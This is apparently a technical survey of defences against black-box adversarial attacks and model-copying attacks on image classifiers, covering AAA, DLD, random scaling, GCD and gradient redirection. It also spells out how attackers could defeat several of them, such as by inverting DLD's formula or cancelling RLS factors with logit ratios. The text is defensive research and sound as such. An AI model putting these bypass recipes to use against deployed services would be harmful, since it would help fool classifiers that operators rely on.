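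AAA-linear probably suffers more because an attacker can exploit its two weaknesses in turn. Raising the displayed value takes the attacker all the way down through an interval. The search then stalls at the border, where the displayed value drops suddenly. An attacker who switches to lowering the value accepts the step across. AAA-sine has no such drop, and the attacker can go the wrong way at each turning point of its curve. A defender who considered only the ordinary attack would choose the linear curve, which does worse against an attacker who switches.

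Dashtbani and colleagues gave the attacker a larger budget of 10,000 queries. On a CIFAR-10 model with AAA-sine, the ordinary Square attack succeeded on 46% of pictures. Switching after 5 failures raised this to 75%, and switching after 10 raised it to 81%. The extra queries alone would not have produced this gain, since the ordinary attack had already reached 44% after 1,000 queries.

Successful attacks that used switching still needed 2,946 queries on average against AAA-sine, roughly 26 times the average of about 115 for an undefended model. Without switching, successful attacks on AAA-sine also took 115 on average. The increase could be enough to protect a service that strictly limits queries. In *Mitigating Black-Box Score-Based Query Attacks via Gradient Confusion*, Javeri, Hezareh and colleagues (2026) found that with only 1,000 queries per picture, the Pendulum attack raised the success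 rate against AAA-sine from 27% to 41% on ViT-B/16, a transformer for images. The ordinary attack succeeded on 98% of pictures when there was no defence.

### Why switching is enough

If AAA hits its target exactly, the displayed margin depends on the picture only through the true margin. Writing D for the curve that turns one into the other, the chain rule gives

$$\nabla_x\, l_{\text{shown}} = D'(l)\;\nabla_x\, l$$

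The slope of the curve, D′(l), is a single number, so it can shrink, stretch or reverse the true gradient but cannot change its direction in any other way. The gradient of the displayed scores therefore always points along the true gradient or exactly against it, and an attacker who tries both directions will try the right one. A luring network, by contrast, can change the relative effects of individual pixels.

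Javeri and colleagues measured the angle between the displayed and true directions during 100 steps of Square attack on ten CIFAR-10 pictures. With AAA, the average soon settled at about 8 to 10 degrees, and they conclude that the defence misdirects the search only briefly. But a small angle doesn't show that the attacker is making progress, because a stalled search could produce the same measurement. The curve slopes the right way as the attacker approaches the dip at 4.3, so the local direction is correct even though further progress will look like failure.

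### A curve made of fragments

Fu and colleagues conclude that any smooth curve will have this weakness, because each rising or falling stretch gives the attacker something to follow. Their own defence, Dashed Line Defense (DLD), breaks the curve into short pieces that alternate between two branches. Let b be the bottom of the interval that contains the true margin l, so b = ⌊l/τ⌋τ. The branches are

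$$l_{\text{high}} = b + h\tau + (1-h)(l - b)$$

$$l_{\text{low}} = b + h\tau - h\,(l - b)$$

The parameter h, between 0 and 1, sets the height at which the branches meet. As the true margin falls, the displayed value falls on the high branch, as it would without a defence, but rises on the low branch. Which branch applies depends on the position of l within its interval. In the main experiments τ is 6, h is 0.3, and the branches alternate in bands 0.12 wide, so a small change in the true margin can move a picture from one branch to the other.

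| True margin | High branch | Low branch |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5.3 | 0.3 |
| 4 | 4.6 | 0.6 |
| 1 | 2.5 | 1.5 |
| 0 | 1.8 | 1.8 |

Suppose the attacker's best candidate so far has a true margin of 4 and lies on the low branch, so the service displays 0.6. A new candidate with a true margin of 1 would be a great improvement, but the service displays 1.5 for it on the low branch or 2.5 on the high one, so the attacker rejects it either way. The attacker likewise rejects every other better candidate in the interval that doesn't change the label. An attacker usually gets stuck this way quickly, because the low branch always looks better than the high one.

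Switching direction creates the opposite trap. The attacker now prefers the high branch and, once there, keeps only candidates with larger true margins. This phase wastes the attacker's time and also moves the attack further from causing a misclassification.

### How DLD performed

Fu and colleagues compared DLD with AAA and with random input noise, which slightly alters each picture before it is classified. They gave Square attack four rules for keeping candidates. The "random" rule keeps a worse candidate half the time. Simulated annealing also keeps some worse candidates, but becomes stricter as the attack proceeds. The table gives accuracy on WideResNet-50, with the better of two noise levels.

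| Attacker's rule | No defence | Input noise | AAA-sine | AAA-linear | DLD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 1.6% | 53.3% | 52.4% | 73.4% | 72.3% |
| Switching | 5.9% | 55.7% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 71.9% |
| Random | 36.4% | 53.1% | 55.8% | 70.8% | 64.8% |
| Simulated annealing | 58.1% | 56.2% | 55.9% | 61.9% | 60.9% |
| **Worst case** | 1.6% | 53.1% | 36.8% | 22.2% | 60.9% |

DLD has the best worst-case result on all three networks, including 66.3% on RegNet-Y and 81.4% on MaxViT-T. Input noise came second on those two, with 53.8% and 73.0%. Noise also made WideResNet-50 misclassify about 4% of the pictures before any attack, while DLD never changes the label. DLD still led when Fu and colleagues repeated the tests with an ℓ2 budget.

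Simulated annealing does best against DLD because it depends little on the scores. If a candidate raises the displayed margin by Δ, the attacker keeps it with probability exp(−Δ/t). The "temperature" t starts at 25, shrinks by 0.3% at each step, and resets if the search stalls. Initially, the attacker keeps a candidate that looks worse by 3 points about 89% of the time. After 1,000 steps without a reset, that falls to 9%.

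Such a search wastes even accurate information. It left the undefended WideResNet-50 with 58.1% accuracy, only 2.8 points below the result with DLD. In these tests, DLD forced the attacker back to a method that works almost as badly on an unprotected model, which is a real achievement for a defence that falsifies scores. It also means that the nearly 40% of pictures the attacker still broke were mostly ones that a loosely guided search can break anyway.

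Fu and colleagues call the 60.9% a Nash equilibrium, meaning that neither side would gain by changing its choice. The table doesn't quite support this, since a defender facing simulated annealing would do one point better with AAA-linear, though that difference could easily be chance. A defender who cannot predict the attacker's rule should care more about the worst case, where DLD is clearly ahead.

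When Fu and colleagues made the bands much wider, or put nearly the whole interval on the low branch, DLD came to resemble AAA-linear and the switching attack worked much better.

All these tests used variants of Square attack, with one run each. Fu and colleagues chose it because a benchmark had ranked it the strongest score-based attack, and the alternatives they tried were too weak to be informative. Javeri and colleagues did not include DLD in their later comparison.

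DLD also distorts the scores that honest users see, which its accuracy figures don't measure. With the default bands, it displays a true margin of 5.9 as 0.03. The model assigns its first choice about 365 times the probability of its second, but the user sees a near tie. DLD has no calibration step like AAA's, and Fu and colleagues report no calibration error. They suggest a larger τ where exact scores matter less, but if users hardly need the scores, the service could withhold them.

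### A strong bound and a weaker result

Fu and colleagues also prove a limit on how often the ordinary greedy attack can succeed. The proof covers a randomised version of DLD, in which the service chooses the high branch with probability p for each query and the low branch otherwise. Let η be an upper limit on how much one step of the attack can change the true margin. Even with unlimited queries, the probability of success is at most

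$$p^{\,\lfloor (\tau - \eta)/\eta \rfloor}$$

An attacker who lowers the true margin from τ to zero in small steps must accept many intermediate points. All of them must lie on the high branch, because a single point on the low branch stops all further progress. The chance that they all do shrinks exponentially with the number of steps.

With τ = 6 and p = 0.5, the bound depends heavily on η:

| Largest change per step (η) | Bound on success |
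|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.05% |
| 1 | 3% |
| 2 | 25% |
| 3 | 50% |
| More than 3 | 100% (no guarantee) |

In the experiments, the ordinary attack succeeded against the randomised version on 29.8% of pictures for WideResNet-50, 23.1% for RegNet-Y and 9.7% for MaxViT-T. For WideResNet-50, at least some pictures must not have met the theorem's assumptions with η at 2 or less, because the success rate would otherwise contradict the theorem.

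One assumption is that the unaltered picture has a true margin of at least τ. At τ = 6, the model must assign its top class about 400 times the probability of the second. Many correctly classified ImageNet pictures probably have smaller margins, because many of the 1,000 categories look alike. If a picture starts with a margin of 1, an attacker may need only one lucky step to get it misclassified.

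Fu and colleagues call their limit on step size reasonable because a method exists for checking it. But any network meets the condition if η is large enough, and they don't report η for the networks they tested. Square attack begins with large patches that could plausibly change the margin by several points at once, so a single step might jump over the trap.

The other simplifications don't explain the gap. The proof assumes each new candidate is at least as good as the last, which favours the attacker, and its random choice of branch matches the randomised version exactly. Comparing success rates for pictures with different starting margins would show how much of the gap comes from low margins and how much from large steps. The ranking of the networks doesn't separate these two causes, since a more robust network could have both larger margins and smaller changes per step.

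A second theorem concerns the attacker who switches direction. It gives a minimum for the expected number of switches:

$$2\,\Big\lfloor \frac{\tau - 2\eta}{\eta} \Big\rfloor\, p(1-p)$$

With η = 0.5 and the other values as before, this comes to 5. At 23 failures per switch, the attacker would waste about 115 of 2,500 queries. The theorem therefore guarantees only a modest delay, and the evidence that DLD resists switching comes from the experiments.

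### Reading the true margin from the false one

Fu and colleagues don't recommend using the randomised version, because an attacker could send the same picture repeatedly until two different margins appear. The larger one must come from the high branch, which slopes the right way. They calculate that this takes 5 queries on average at p = 0.5, but the correct figure is 3, because the attacker needs one query to get the first answer and an average of two more to get a different one. The deterministic version always gives the same answer for the same picture, so repeating the query reveals nothing more.

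An attacker who knows τ and h doesn't need to repeat queries against either version. Within an interval, the low branch produces only displays below hτ and the high branch only displays above it, so the displayed number itself identifies the branch. If s is the displayed margin minus the bottom of its interval, the true margin lies above the bottom by

$$l - b = \begin{cases} (h\tau - s)/h & \text{if } s < h\tau \\ (s - h\tau)/(1-h) & \text{if } s \ge h\tau \end{cases}$$

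With τ = 6 and h = 0.3, the dividing line is 1.8. A displayed value of 0.6 is below it, so the true margin is (1.8 − 0.6)/0.3 = 4. A displayed value of 2.5 is above it, so the true margin is (2.5 − 1.8)/0.7 = 1. The attacker can convert every answer this way and run the ordinary attack on the results, as if the model had no defence. That attack left an undefended WideResNet-50 with 1.6% accuracy.

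None of the four rules in Fu and colleagues' tests uses this conversion, and nobody seems to have published an experiment with it. Their argument for DLD depends on the attacker not knowing which branch a candidate is on. An attacker who only compares displayed margins can't tell, but one who knows the formula can. Rounding the scores would make the conversion less precise, especially on the low branch, where the calculation multiplies any error by more than three.

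AAA-linear has the same weakness, since reflecting a displayed margin about the midpoint again restores the true margin, though the calibration step makes the recovery less exact. AAA-sine hides more because several true margins can produce the same displayed margin. For example, a displayed margin of 3 could come from a true margin of about 0.6, 3 or 5.4.

The defender could keep τ and h secret, but an attacker may be able to work them out from ordinary queries. With the default settings, about half of all pictures fall on the low branch, which squeezes their displayed margins into the bottom 1.8 points of each interval, while the other half spread over the remaining 4.2. If true margins are spread fairly evenly within the intervals, a chart of the displayed margins of many unaltered pictures would be more than twice as dense in the lower part of each interval as in the upper part, and the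 attacker could read both τ and h from the repeating steps.

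## False scores from random scaling and from gradient calculation

AAA and DLD apply a fixed curve to the true margin, so an attacker can search the curve in both directions or, in some cases, undo it with a formula. A defender can instead add randomness, so that the same picture gets different scores each time, or calculate the false scores from the model's gradients, so that the scores point the attacker in a wrong direction.

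Randomness hides the direction the attacker is looking for by making some scores too high and others too low, but these errors cancel out over many queries. A defence that gives the attacker a wrong direction instead introduces a bias, which repeated queries don't remove.

### Noise in the picture or in the scores

Query attacks assume that the returned score is the model's score for the exact picture the attacker sent. *On the Effectiveness of Small Input Noise* (Byun, Go and Kim, 2021) breaks that assumption by adding a little random noise to every incoming picture. *Random Noise Defense Against Query-Based Black-Box Attacks* (Qin, Fan and colleagues, 2021) analyses the same idea for an attacker who compares the scores before and after a test step of size μ. The defender adds fresh noise of size ν to both pictures, which hides the effect of the step if ν is large compared with μ. An attacker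 can respond with bigger steps, but these give a cruder estimate of the gradient.

The defender can't raise ν freely, because the noise also changes labels. Dashtbani and colleagues tested input noise on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10 with 10,000 queries per picture. At ν = 0.01 the model lost 0.8 points of accuracy and Square attack still succeeded on 90% of pictures. At ν = 0.02 it lost 3.4 points and the attack succeeded on 79%.

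*Boundary Defense Against Black-box Adversarial Attacks* (Aithal and Li, 2022) adds noise to the model's scores only when its top confidence is below a threshold. Attacks have to pass close to the boundary between classes, where confidence is low, but most ordinary images are far from it. With a threshold of 0.3 on ImageNet, the four score-based attacks tested succeeded at most 8% of the time, and accuracy fell by 0.5 to 1.5 points. Because the noise can change the label, it also disrupts label-only attacks.

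Those results are for attackers who want one particular wrong label. An attacker who would accept any wrong label may already succeed when the answer is scrambled. Later comparisons report weaker results, but they use a simpler version that adds noise to the logits of every picture, so they don't test the threshold.

### Multiplying the logits by a random number

Random Logit Scaling (RLS), the defence that Dashtbani and colleagues propose, never changes the label. For each query the service draws a positive number m at random and multiplies all the logits by it:

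$$z' = m\,z, \qquad m \sim \text{Uniform}(a, b)$$

In most of the experiments, a is 0.5 and b is either 10 or 1,000. Multiplying by a positive number m keeps the classes in order but changes the gaps between them. It raises the ratio between any two classes' probabilities to the power m.

The cat photograph from the first worked example shows the effect. The attacker's first candidate really did bring the picture closer to "dog".

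| | Original photograph | Candidate 1 |
|---|---|---|
| True logits (cat, dog, fox) | 4.0, 2.5, 1.0 | 3.6, 2.9, 1.2 |
| True margin | 1.5 | 0.7 |
| True confidence in "cat" | 79% | 63% |
| Random factor m | 0.6 | 2 |
| Displayed logits | 2.4, 1.5, 0.6 | 7.2, 5.8, 2.4 |
| Displayed margin | 0.9 | 1.4 |
| Displayed confidence in "cat" | 64% | 80% |

The attacker sees the margin rise and discards a good candidate. If the defence draws each factor anew from the range 0.5 to 10, this happens about 21% of the time for these two pictures and nearly half the time when the true margins are almost equal.

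The greedy rule makes matters worse for the attacker because it compares every new candidate with the lowest margin displayed so far. Once the service has displayed 0.9 for the original, candidate 1 looks better only if its factor is below about 1.29, which has an 8% chance. The search therefore tends to keep a picture that was given a small factor and reject pictures closer to the boundary.

On 1,000 test pictures, RLS cut Square attack's success rate against the ResNet-18 from 100% to 60% with factors up to 10 and to 43% with factors up to 1,000. SignHunter's success rate fell from 100% to under 20% with either range. When Dashtbani and colleagues ran Square attack on all 10,000 test pictures, it succeeded on 69% with the smaller range and 53% with the larger. They don't explain the difference, which is too large to be chance.

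Honest users get less reliable confidence scores. The expected calibration error rose from 2.7% to 4.0% with the narrower range and 4.5% with the wider one, whereas AAA-sine lowered it to 2.2%.

### What repeated queries recover

An attacker who suspects that the scores are randomized can send each candidate k times and average the answers. Independent errors partly cancel, so the typical error of the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√k. Researchers call this Expectation over Transformation (EOT).

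For RLS, the displayed logits average out to the true logits multiplied by the average factor, which is the same for every picture. With factors drawn uniformly from 0.5 to 10, a single answer typically deviates from that average by 52%, and an average of 100 answers by 5%. Raising the upper limit to 1,000 increases the single-answer deviation only to 58%, and no uniform distribution over positive numbers can exceed that. A wider range therefore adds little protection against an attacker who averages enough logits.

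Dashtbani and colleagues tested averaging with Square attack on the ResNet-18. The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded. The last two rows use a different sample of pictures from the first two.

| Queries per candidate | RLS, 0.5 to 10 | RLS, 0.5 to 1,000 | Input noise, ν = 0.01 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40% | 36% | 57% |
| 10 | 55% | 43% | 83% |
| 25 | 62% | 76% | 97% |
| 100 | 74% | 73% | 84% |

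The wider range helps at ten repeats but no longer does by 25. RLS still resists the attack better than input noise does, and with averaging, each step of the attack needs far more queries. At 100 repeats, 10,000 queries are enough to test only 100 candidates, which probably explains why the attack on input noise becomes less effective again.

Averaging also worked within a fixed budget of 10,000 queries in experiments by Qin and colleagues. Sending each candidate ten times raised the success rate of Square attack against input noise from 70% to 88% on CIFAR-10 and from 65% to 83% on ImageNet. NES, which estimates gradients, did slightly worse with averaging on ImageNet because the repeats left it with fewer steps. Against input noise, averaging gives the attacker the model's average score over noisy versions of the picture rather than its exact score, but that is evidently close enough to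 guide Square attack.

RLS has a weakness that needs no repeats. The same factor multiplies every logit, so it cancels out when the attacker divides one gap by another:

$$\frac{z'_1 - z'_2}{z'_1 - z'_3} = \frac{m(z_1 - z_2)}{m(z_1 - z_3)} = \frac{z_1 - z_2}{z_1 - z_3}$$

In the cat example, the displayed logits give a ratio of 0.9/1.8 = 0.5 for the original and 1.4/4.8 = 0.29 for candidate 1. The ratio falls, as it should, and reaches zero exactly when the "dog" logit equals the "cat" logit. An attacker could run the ordinary search on this ratio with one query per candidate.

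The trick requires at least three scores with enough precision. If a service returned only rounded probabilities, a large factor would make it show 100% for one class and 0% for the rest, and the attacker could not calculate the ratio. Dashtbani and colleagues assume that the service returns the scaled logits, which make the ratio exact. Their tests of adaptive attackers cover averaging but not this calculation.

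If noise can change the label, an attacker can resubmit the same picture until the model makes a mistake. Lucas, Jagielski and colleagues (2023) call this the nag factor in *Randomness in ML Defenses Helps Persistent Attackers and Hinders Evaluators*. If the model labels a picture correctly with probability p on each attempt, it gets all N attempts right with probability p^N. At p = 0.95, an attacker who tries 20 times has a 64% chance of at least one error. RLS avoids this problem because it never changes the label.

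Lucas and colleagues recommend deterministic defences where possible, though determinism lowered accuracy under attack in one of their three test cases. That case was DiffPure, which adds noise to a picture and then removes it with a generative model. Its accuracy under attack was 88% with fresh noise and 67% with one fixed noise pattern. *ADS-C* (2026), which concerns false scores as a defence against copying, also favours determinism, as Fu and colleagues do for DLD.

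Making the scaling factor deterministic doesn't by itself stop an attacker from averaging out the errors. Suppose an RLS service derived the factor from the pixel values, so that the same picture always got the same factor. The attacker could change one pixel by one colour step to get a new factor, and average the scores over many nearly identical pictures. False scores still mislead the attacker after this kind of averaging only if they are wrong in the same way for nearly identical pictures.

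### How the Gradient Confusion Defense calculates its scores

Javeri and colleagues, one of whom also worked on RLS, designed the Gradient Confusion Defense (GCD) to produce such a consistent error. Let p be the model's true probabilities for a picture, with class i first and class j second, and let f = p_i − p_j be the gap that the attacker wants to close. The service returns different probabilities p̃, and the attacker sees the gap f̃ between the two highest of those. GCD looks for the p̃ that solves

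$$\min_{\tilde p}\; \big\langle \nabla_x f(x),\, \nabla_x \tilde f(x) \big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert p - \tilde p \rVert_1 \le \xi$$

The angle brackets denote the inner product of the true gradient and the gradient exposed to the attacker. It is positive when the two gradients point in broadly the same direction, zero when they are at right angles, and negative when they point in broadly opposite directions. If it is negative, a small step along the exposed gradient that narrows the displayed gap widens the true gap.

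The limit ξ keeps the scores usable by capping the sum of all the changes to the probabilities. Javeri and colleagues set it to 0.5, so the defence can move up to 25 percentage points from one class to another.

The problem is circular, because the exposed gradient depends on how the returned scores change when the picture changes, and the returned scores are what GCD is trying to find. Javeri and colleagues get round this with an approximation:

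1. **Borrow the model's Jacobian.** The returned scores should stay close to the true ones, so GCD assumes that the false logits react to each pixel as the true logits do. The Jacobian J holds those reactions, with one column for the gradient of each class's logit.
2. **Calculate a target direction.** Under that assumption, the exposed gradient that best opposes the true one comes from

$$g^* = -J^\top J\; \nabla_z f$$

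Here ∇_z f describes how the true gap changes with each logit. Each entry of the matrix JᵀJ measures how much changing the picture to raise one class's logit also raises another's.

3. **Search for matching probabilities.** A standard numerical solver, a trust-region interior-point method, looks for the p̃ whose ∇_z f̃ has the largest inner product with g\*, within the limit ξ. On ImageNet the solver adjusts only 20 of the 1,000 classes, those with the ten largest and ten smallest values in g\*.
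4. **Restore a valid answer.** GCD divides the results by their sum so that they add up to 1. If the top class has changed, it adds the difference between the new top score and the original class's score to the latter and subtracts it from the former. In effect it swaps them, so scores of 35% for "cat" and 45% for "dog" become 45% and 35%.

GCD needs the model's gradients for every query, whereas AAA and RLS need only its scores.

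### How far false scores can turn an attacker

The stated aim is for the exposed gradient to oppose the true one, but the approximation makes this hard to achieve. For returned probabilities p̃ with gap f̃, the displayed gap changes with the logits as follows:

$$\frac{\partial \tilde f}{\partial z_k} = \begin{cases} \;\;\,\tilde p_i\,(1 - \tilde f) & \text{for the top class } i \\ -\tilde p_j\,(1 + \tilde f) & \text{for the runner-up } j \\ -\tilde p_k\,\tilde f & \text{for any other class } k \end{cases}$$

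The value for the top class is never negative, and the values for the other classes are never positive. Whatever probabilities the solver chooses, lowering the displayed gap lowers a weighted average of the top class's leads over the wrong classes, so at least one wrong class must gain on the top class. Under its own approximation, GCD can change which wrong class the attacker moves towards but cannot turn the attacker away from all of them.

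For the original cat photograph, the true probabilities are 79% for cat, 18% for dog and 4% for fox. Suppose GCD returned 79%, 0% and 21% instead, which is well within the limit. If the gradients of the three logits are equally long and at right angles to one another, the exposed gradient is about 56° away from the true one. The attacker would then push the photograph towards "fox" instead of "dog", which may take longer but still produces an error. An angle above 90° would require pictures where moving towards one wrong class means moving away from another.

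Javeri and colleagues' measurements fit this analysis. In the CIFAR-10 test that gave 8° to 10° for AAA, the average angle with GCD stayed at about 25° to 28°. For ten ImageNet pictures, they report angles between 24.5° and 84.4°, many near 50°. Unlike AAA, GCD tilts the direction throughout the attack, but none of these angles is large enough to reverse it.

### What the two theorems establish

One of Javeri and colleagues' theorems connects the angle to the mistakes of an attacker who uses the greedy rule. Suppose the attacker tries a random step of size μ. A wrong decision means keeping a step that widens the true gap or rejecting one that narrows it. If θ is the angle between the true and exposed gradients, then

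$$\Pr[\text{wrong decision}] \;\ge\; \frac{\theta}{\pi} \;-\; \frac{\mu d}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\left(\frac{L}{\lVert\nabla f\rVert} + \frac{\tilde L}{\lVert\nabla \tilde f\rVert}\right)$$

Here d is the number of values in the picture, and L and L̃ are upper limits on how quickly the two gradients can change from one point to another.

The first term comes from geometry. For very small steps, each gradient divides the possible directions into an uphill half and a downhill half. The two divisions disagree on a share θ/π of the directions (with θ in radians), which is none at 0°, half at 90° and all at 180°. The second term allows for larger steps, over which the gradients no longer predict the change accurately.

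This is the kind of bound a defender needs, because it guarantees a minimum number of mistakes, but that minimum is modest at the measured angles. An angle of 25° to 28° means wrong decisions on 14% to 16% of very small steps, compared with 4% to 6% for AAA. An attacker following a gradient tilted by 27° would still make 89% as much progress per small step as one following the true gradient.

The guarantee also weakens quickly as steps grow, because the correction is multiplied by d, which is 3,072 for CIFAR-10. If both fractions in the brackets were 1, the correction would cancel a 15% error rate once μ exceeded about 0.00006. Square attack, the most prominent attack in the experiments, changes whole patches of a picture at once, so the theorem has little bearing on it.

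The other theorem concerns attackers who estimate gradients. It covers a version of the defence that returns the true scores with probability p and the false ones otherwise. After T steps, leaving aside some smoothing of the two functions,

$$\text{average of } \lVert\nabla f\rVert^2 \;\le\; \frac{C}{p\sqrt{T}} \;-\; \frac{1-p}{p}\; \text{average of } \langle\nabla f, \nabla\tilde f\rangle$$

where C depends on p, the model and the size of the picture. The attacker's search has settled when the left side is close to zero. Javeri and colleagues reason that a negative inner product raises the right side, so the attacker needs more steps.

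But the right side is only an upper bound. Raising it allows a slower attack but doesn't guarantee one, so the theorem alone does not prove that GCD slows attackers down. Fu and colleagues make the same objection to Qin and colleagues' theory of input noise, which gives an upper bound on how often the noise misleads an attacker, while a defender needs a lower bound.

At the measured angles of 25° to 28°, the inner product is positive, so the last term lowers the bound instead of raising it. Because the deployed defence always returns false scores, p is zero and the bound is infinite, so the defender learns nothing from it.

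### Results on CIFAR-10 and ImageNet

The experimental results are much stronger than the theory. The table gives success rates for attacks on a ResNet-18 for CIFAR-10, with at most 1,000 queries per image. The perturbation budgets are 0.05 in the ℓ∞ norm and 1 in the ℓ2 norm, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1. BruSLe changes only a small number of pixels.

| Attack | No defence | Input noise | RLS | AAA-sine | GCD |
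|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Square, ℓ2 | 87.76% | 24.92% | 12.76% | 9.77% | **4.15%** |
| Square, ℓ∞ | 99.38% | 80.52% | 47.31% | 43.41% | **30.71%** |
| SignHunter, ℓ∞ | 98.97% | 66.49% | 21.06% | 32.09% | **14.53%** |
| Bandits, ℓ2 | 82.68% | 11.63% | 4.15% | 3.33% | **0.94%** |
| Bandits, ℓ∞ | 98.03% | 41.47% | **25.11%** | 38.08% | 28.12% |
| BruSLe, ℓ0 | 79.78% | 82.90% | 51.77% | 66.78% | **38.59%** |

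GCD has the best result in five of the six rows and doesn't reduce the model's accuracy. It beats AAA by 13 points against Square ℓ∞ and by 28 points against BruSLe.

GCD's lead shrinks or disappears on ImageNet. With ResNet-50, GCD limited the success rate of Bandits ℓ∞ to 36% and of SignHunter to 20%, only one or two points better than the next defence, and AAA did best against Square ℓ∞. With ViT-B/16, the plain Square ℓ∞ attack succeeded on 26.74% of images with AAA and 33.83% with GCD, and SignHunter succeeded on 15% with AAA and 21% with GCD. GCD was best only against Bandits, and its lead against the ℓ∞ version was less than half a point.

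A tilt of 27° can hardly explain the fall from 99% to 31% on CIFAR-10. Successful Square ℓ∞ attacks took an average of 11 queries with GCD, compared with 112 on the undefended model. Most attacks must therefore have either succeeded almost at once or failed, which looks more like a search that gets trapped than one that makes a wrong decision one time in seven.

A plausible cause is the step that the approximation leaves out. The solver runs again for every picture, so its answer may jump between two nearly identical pictures, much as DLD jumps between its branches. The solver can also make the inner product smaller by flattening the displayed gap instead of tilting it, which would leave the attacker with little to follow. Plotting the returned scores along a line between two neighbouring pictures would show whether either happens.

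### What honest users and the service pay

GCD changed the scores by an average of 0.58 over 1,000 ImageNet pictures, and by as much as 1.25, although its stated limit is 0.5. It rescales the scores and repairs the label after the solver has applied the limit, which may explain the excess. A change of 0.58 means 29 percentage points of probability have moved between classes. The average change was 0.33 for RLS, 0.28 for AAA and 0.11 for input noise. Javeri and colleagues keep the top label but don't report a calibration error, so it is unclear how far a user could trust its confidence score.

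They put the extra computing time at about 15% per picture. That is less than one might expect, since calculating a gradient usually takes at least as long as classifying the picture. A service would want to measure the increase on its own hardware.

### The worst case so far

Javeri and colleagues also tried two adaptive attacks built on Square ℓ∞ against ViT-B/16. One averages ten answers per candidate, and the other, the Pendulum attack, switches direction when it stalls. They judge each defence by the more successful of the two, which puts GCD well ahead. This leaves out the plain attack, which an attacker could also use and which worked better against GCD than either adaptive attack.

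| Attack | AAA-sine | GCD |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 26.74% | 33.83% |
| Averaging | 21.94% | 24.04% |
| Pendulum | 40.53% | 30.12% |
| **Worst case** | 40.53% | 33.83% |

GCD is still ahead of AAA by nearly seven points, but its lead over RLS is less certain. Averaging succeeded against RLS on 36.19% of pictures, only 2.4 points more than GCD's worst case, and a difference that small could be chance with 1,000 pictures.

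Neither adaptive attack targets GCD. One averages ten answers to the same query, which doesn't help against GCD because it is deterministic and gives the same answer each time. The other, the Pendulum attack, exploits the shape of AAA's curve. The limit of 1,000 queries also favours the defender, since successful Pendulum attacks on AAA-sine needed more than 1,000 queries on average when the budget was 10,000. Nobody seems to have tested GCD with a budget of 10,000 queries.

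An attack designed for GCD could start from its approximation, which assumes that the false logits react to changes in the picture as the true ones do. The attacker picks one wrong class, such as "dog", and tracks the log of the displayed probability of "cat" minus the log of the displayed probability of "dog". This equals the difference between the two false logits. If GCD's assumption holds, every change in this difference reflects real progress towards "dog" or a real setback, however the solver has rearranged the probabilities, so GCD can mislead the attacker only where the assumption fails.

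## Misleading an attacker who trains a copy of the model

To get a surrogate close to the target, an attacker can train a copy on the target's answers to many inputs. A defender can try to spoil the copy by altering those answers.

Most research on spoiling copies is meant to protect a company's investment, so a defence counts as successful if the copy is inaccurate. A defender worried about adversarial examples needs to know how often examples crafted using the copy fool the target, but few experiments measure this.

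### From a copy to an attack

If the copy is exact, the attacker effectively has white-box access to the original. *High Accuracy and High Fidelity Extraction of Neural Networks* (2019) describes an attack that recovers a network's parameters up to rounding errors. Every adversarial example made on the recovered copies also fooled the original networks.

Rougher copies also help attackers. In *Imitation Attacks and Defenses for Black-box Machine Translation Systems*, Wallace, Stern and Song (2020) copied the English–German services of Google, Bing and Systran, for an estimated data cost of as little as $10. They used the copies to craft attacks, such as nonsense sentences that translate into threats in German. Between 11% and 23% of the attacks that worked on a copy also worked on the real service. Attacks crafted on a separate model trained on public data worked on Google's service 8.8%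 of the time, about half as often as those crafted on the copy.

In *Model Extraction and Adversarial Transferability, Your BERT is Vulnerable!*, He, Lyu and colleagues (2021) found a similar advantage with text classifiers. They used the copy's gradients to choose which words to misspell. On a news-topic classifier, 47.5% of these attacks transferred, compared with at most 25.6% for three attacks that did not use the gradients.

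### How an answer moves the copy

Suppose the target returns probability y_i for class i, and the copy, with parameters θ, gives that class probability f_i(x; θ). Ordinary training on this answer moves θ in the direction

$$\sum_i y_i\, \nabla_\theta \log f_i(x;\theta)$$

Each class contributes the direction that would make the copy more confident in that class, weighted by the target's probability for it. The defender controls the weights but not the directions.

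Mazeika, Li and Forsyth (2022), in *How to Steer Your Adversary*, use those weights to push the copy in a direction z of the defender's choice. Their method, gradient redirection, looks for altered probabilities ỹ that solve

$$\max_{\tilde y}\; \Big\langle \sum_i \tilde y_i\, \nabla_\theta \log f_i(x;\theta),\; z \Big\rangle \quad \text{subject to} \quad \lVert \tilde y - y \rVert_1 \le \epsilon$$

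where ỹ must still be a valid set of probabilities. The limit ε works like the one in GCD: the defender can move at most ε/2 of the probability from some classes to others.

For each class, the defender calculates a value v_i, the inner product of that class's direction with z. This value measures how strongly probability on that class pushes the copy the desired way. The defender then moves ε/2 of the probability from the classes with the lowest values to the class with the highest. Mazeika and colleagues prove that no other change within the limit does better.

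An invented example shows the effect of the limit:

| | Cat | Dog | Fox | Push along z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Value v_i | −1 | 2 | 3 | |
| True answer | 0.70 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0 |
| Altered answer, ε = 0.2 | 0.60 | 0.20 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| Altered answer, ε = 0.8 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.50 | 1.6 |

The larger change pushes four times as hard but also changes the answer to "fox", so an honest user gets a wrong answer. Unlike AAA or random scaling, gradient redirection doesn't guarantee that the top label stays the same, so it causes extra mistakes as well as distorting the probabilities.

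Calculating the values takes about as much computation as three extra runs of the network, however many classes there are. For a bird classifier with 200 classes, producing an altered answer took 0.42 seconds, compared with 2.66 seconds for the best earlier method.

### Why the defender needs a good stand-in

The formula contains the copy's gradients, which the defender can't see. Mazeika and colleagues therefore calculate the changes on a stand-in, a network that the defender trains to imitate the attacker's copy. If the two networks react differently to the same answer, a change that pushes the stand-in along z may do nothing to the copy.

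In the experiments, changes calculated on a randomly initialised stand-in carried over very poorly to the copy. Training the stand-in on the attacker's own queries worked better than training it on the defender's data. Stopping after 10 of the usual 50 passes through the data gave the strongest defence in most cases. The changes still worked when the copy had a different architecture from the stand-in.

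They set z to a vector of ones, which pushes every parameter of the copy upwards. This direction is the same for every picture, so the pushes add up. A more obvious choice is the opposite of the direction in which the true answer would move the copy, but that direction differs from picture to picture, so the pushes can cancel out.

The experiments favour the defender by assuming that the attacker submits all the queries in one batch, and that the defender can train the stand-in on them before the attacker starts training. A real service has to answer each query as it arrives and may not know which ones come from an attacker. Mazeika and colleagues acknowledge that a live service would have to keep retraining the stand-in.

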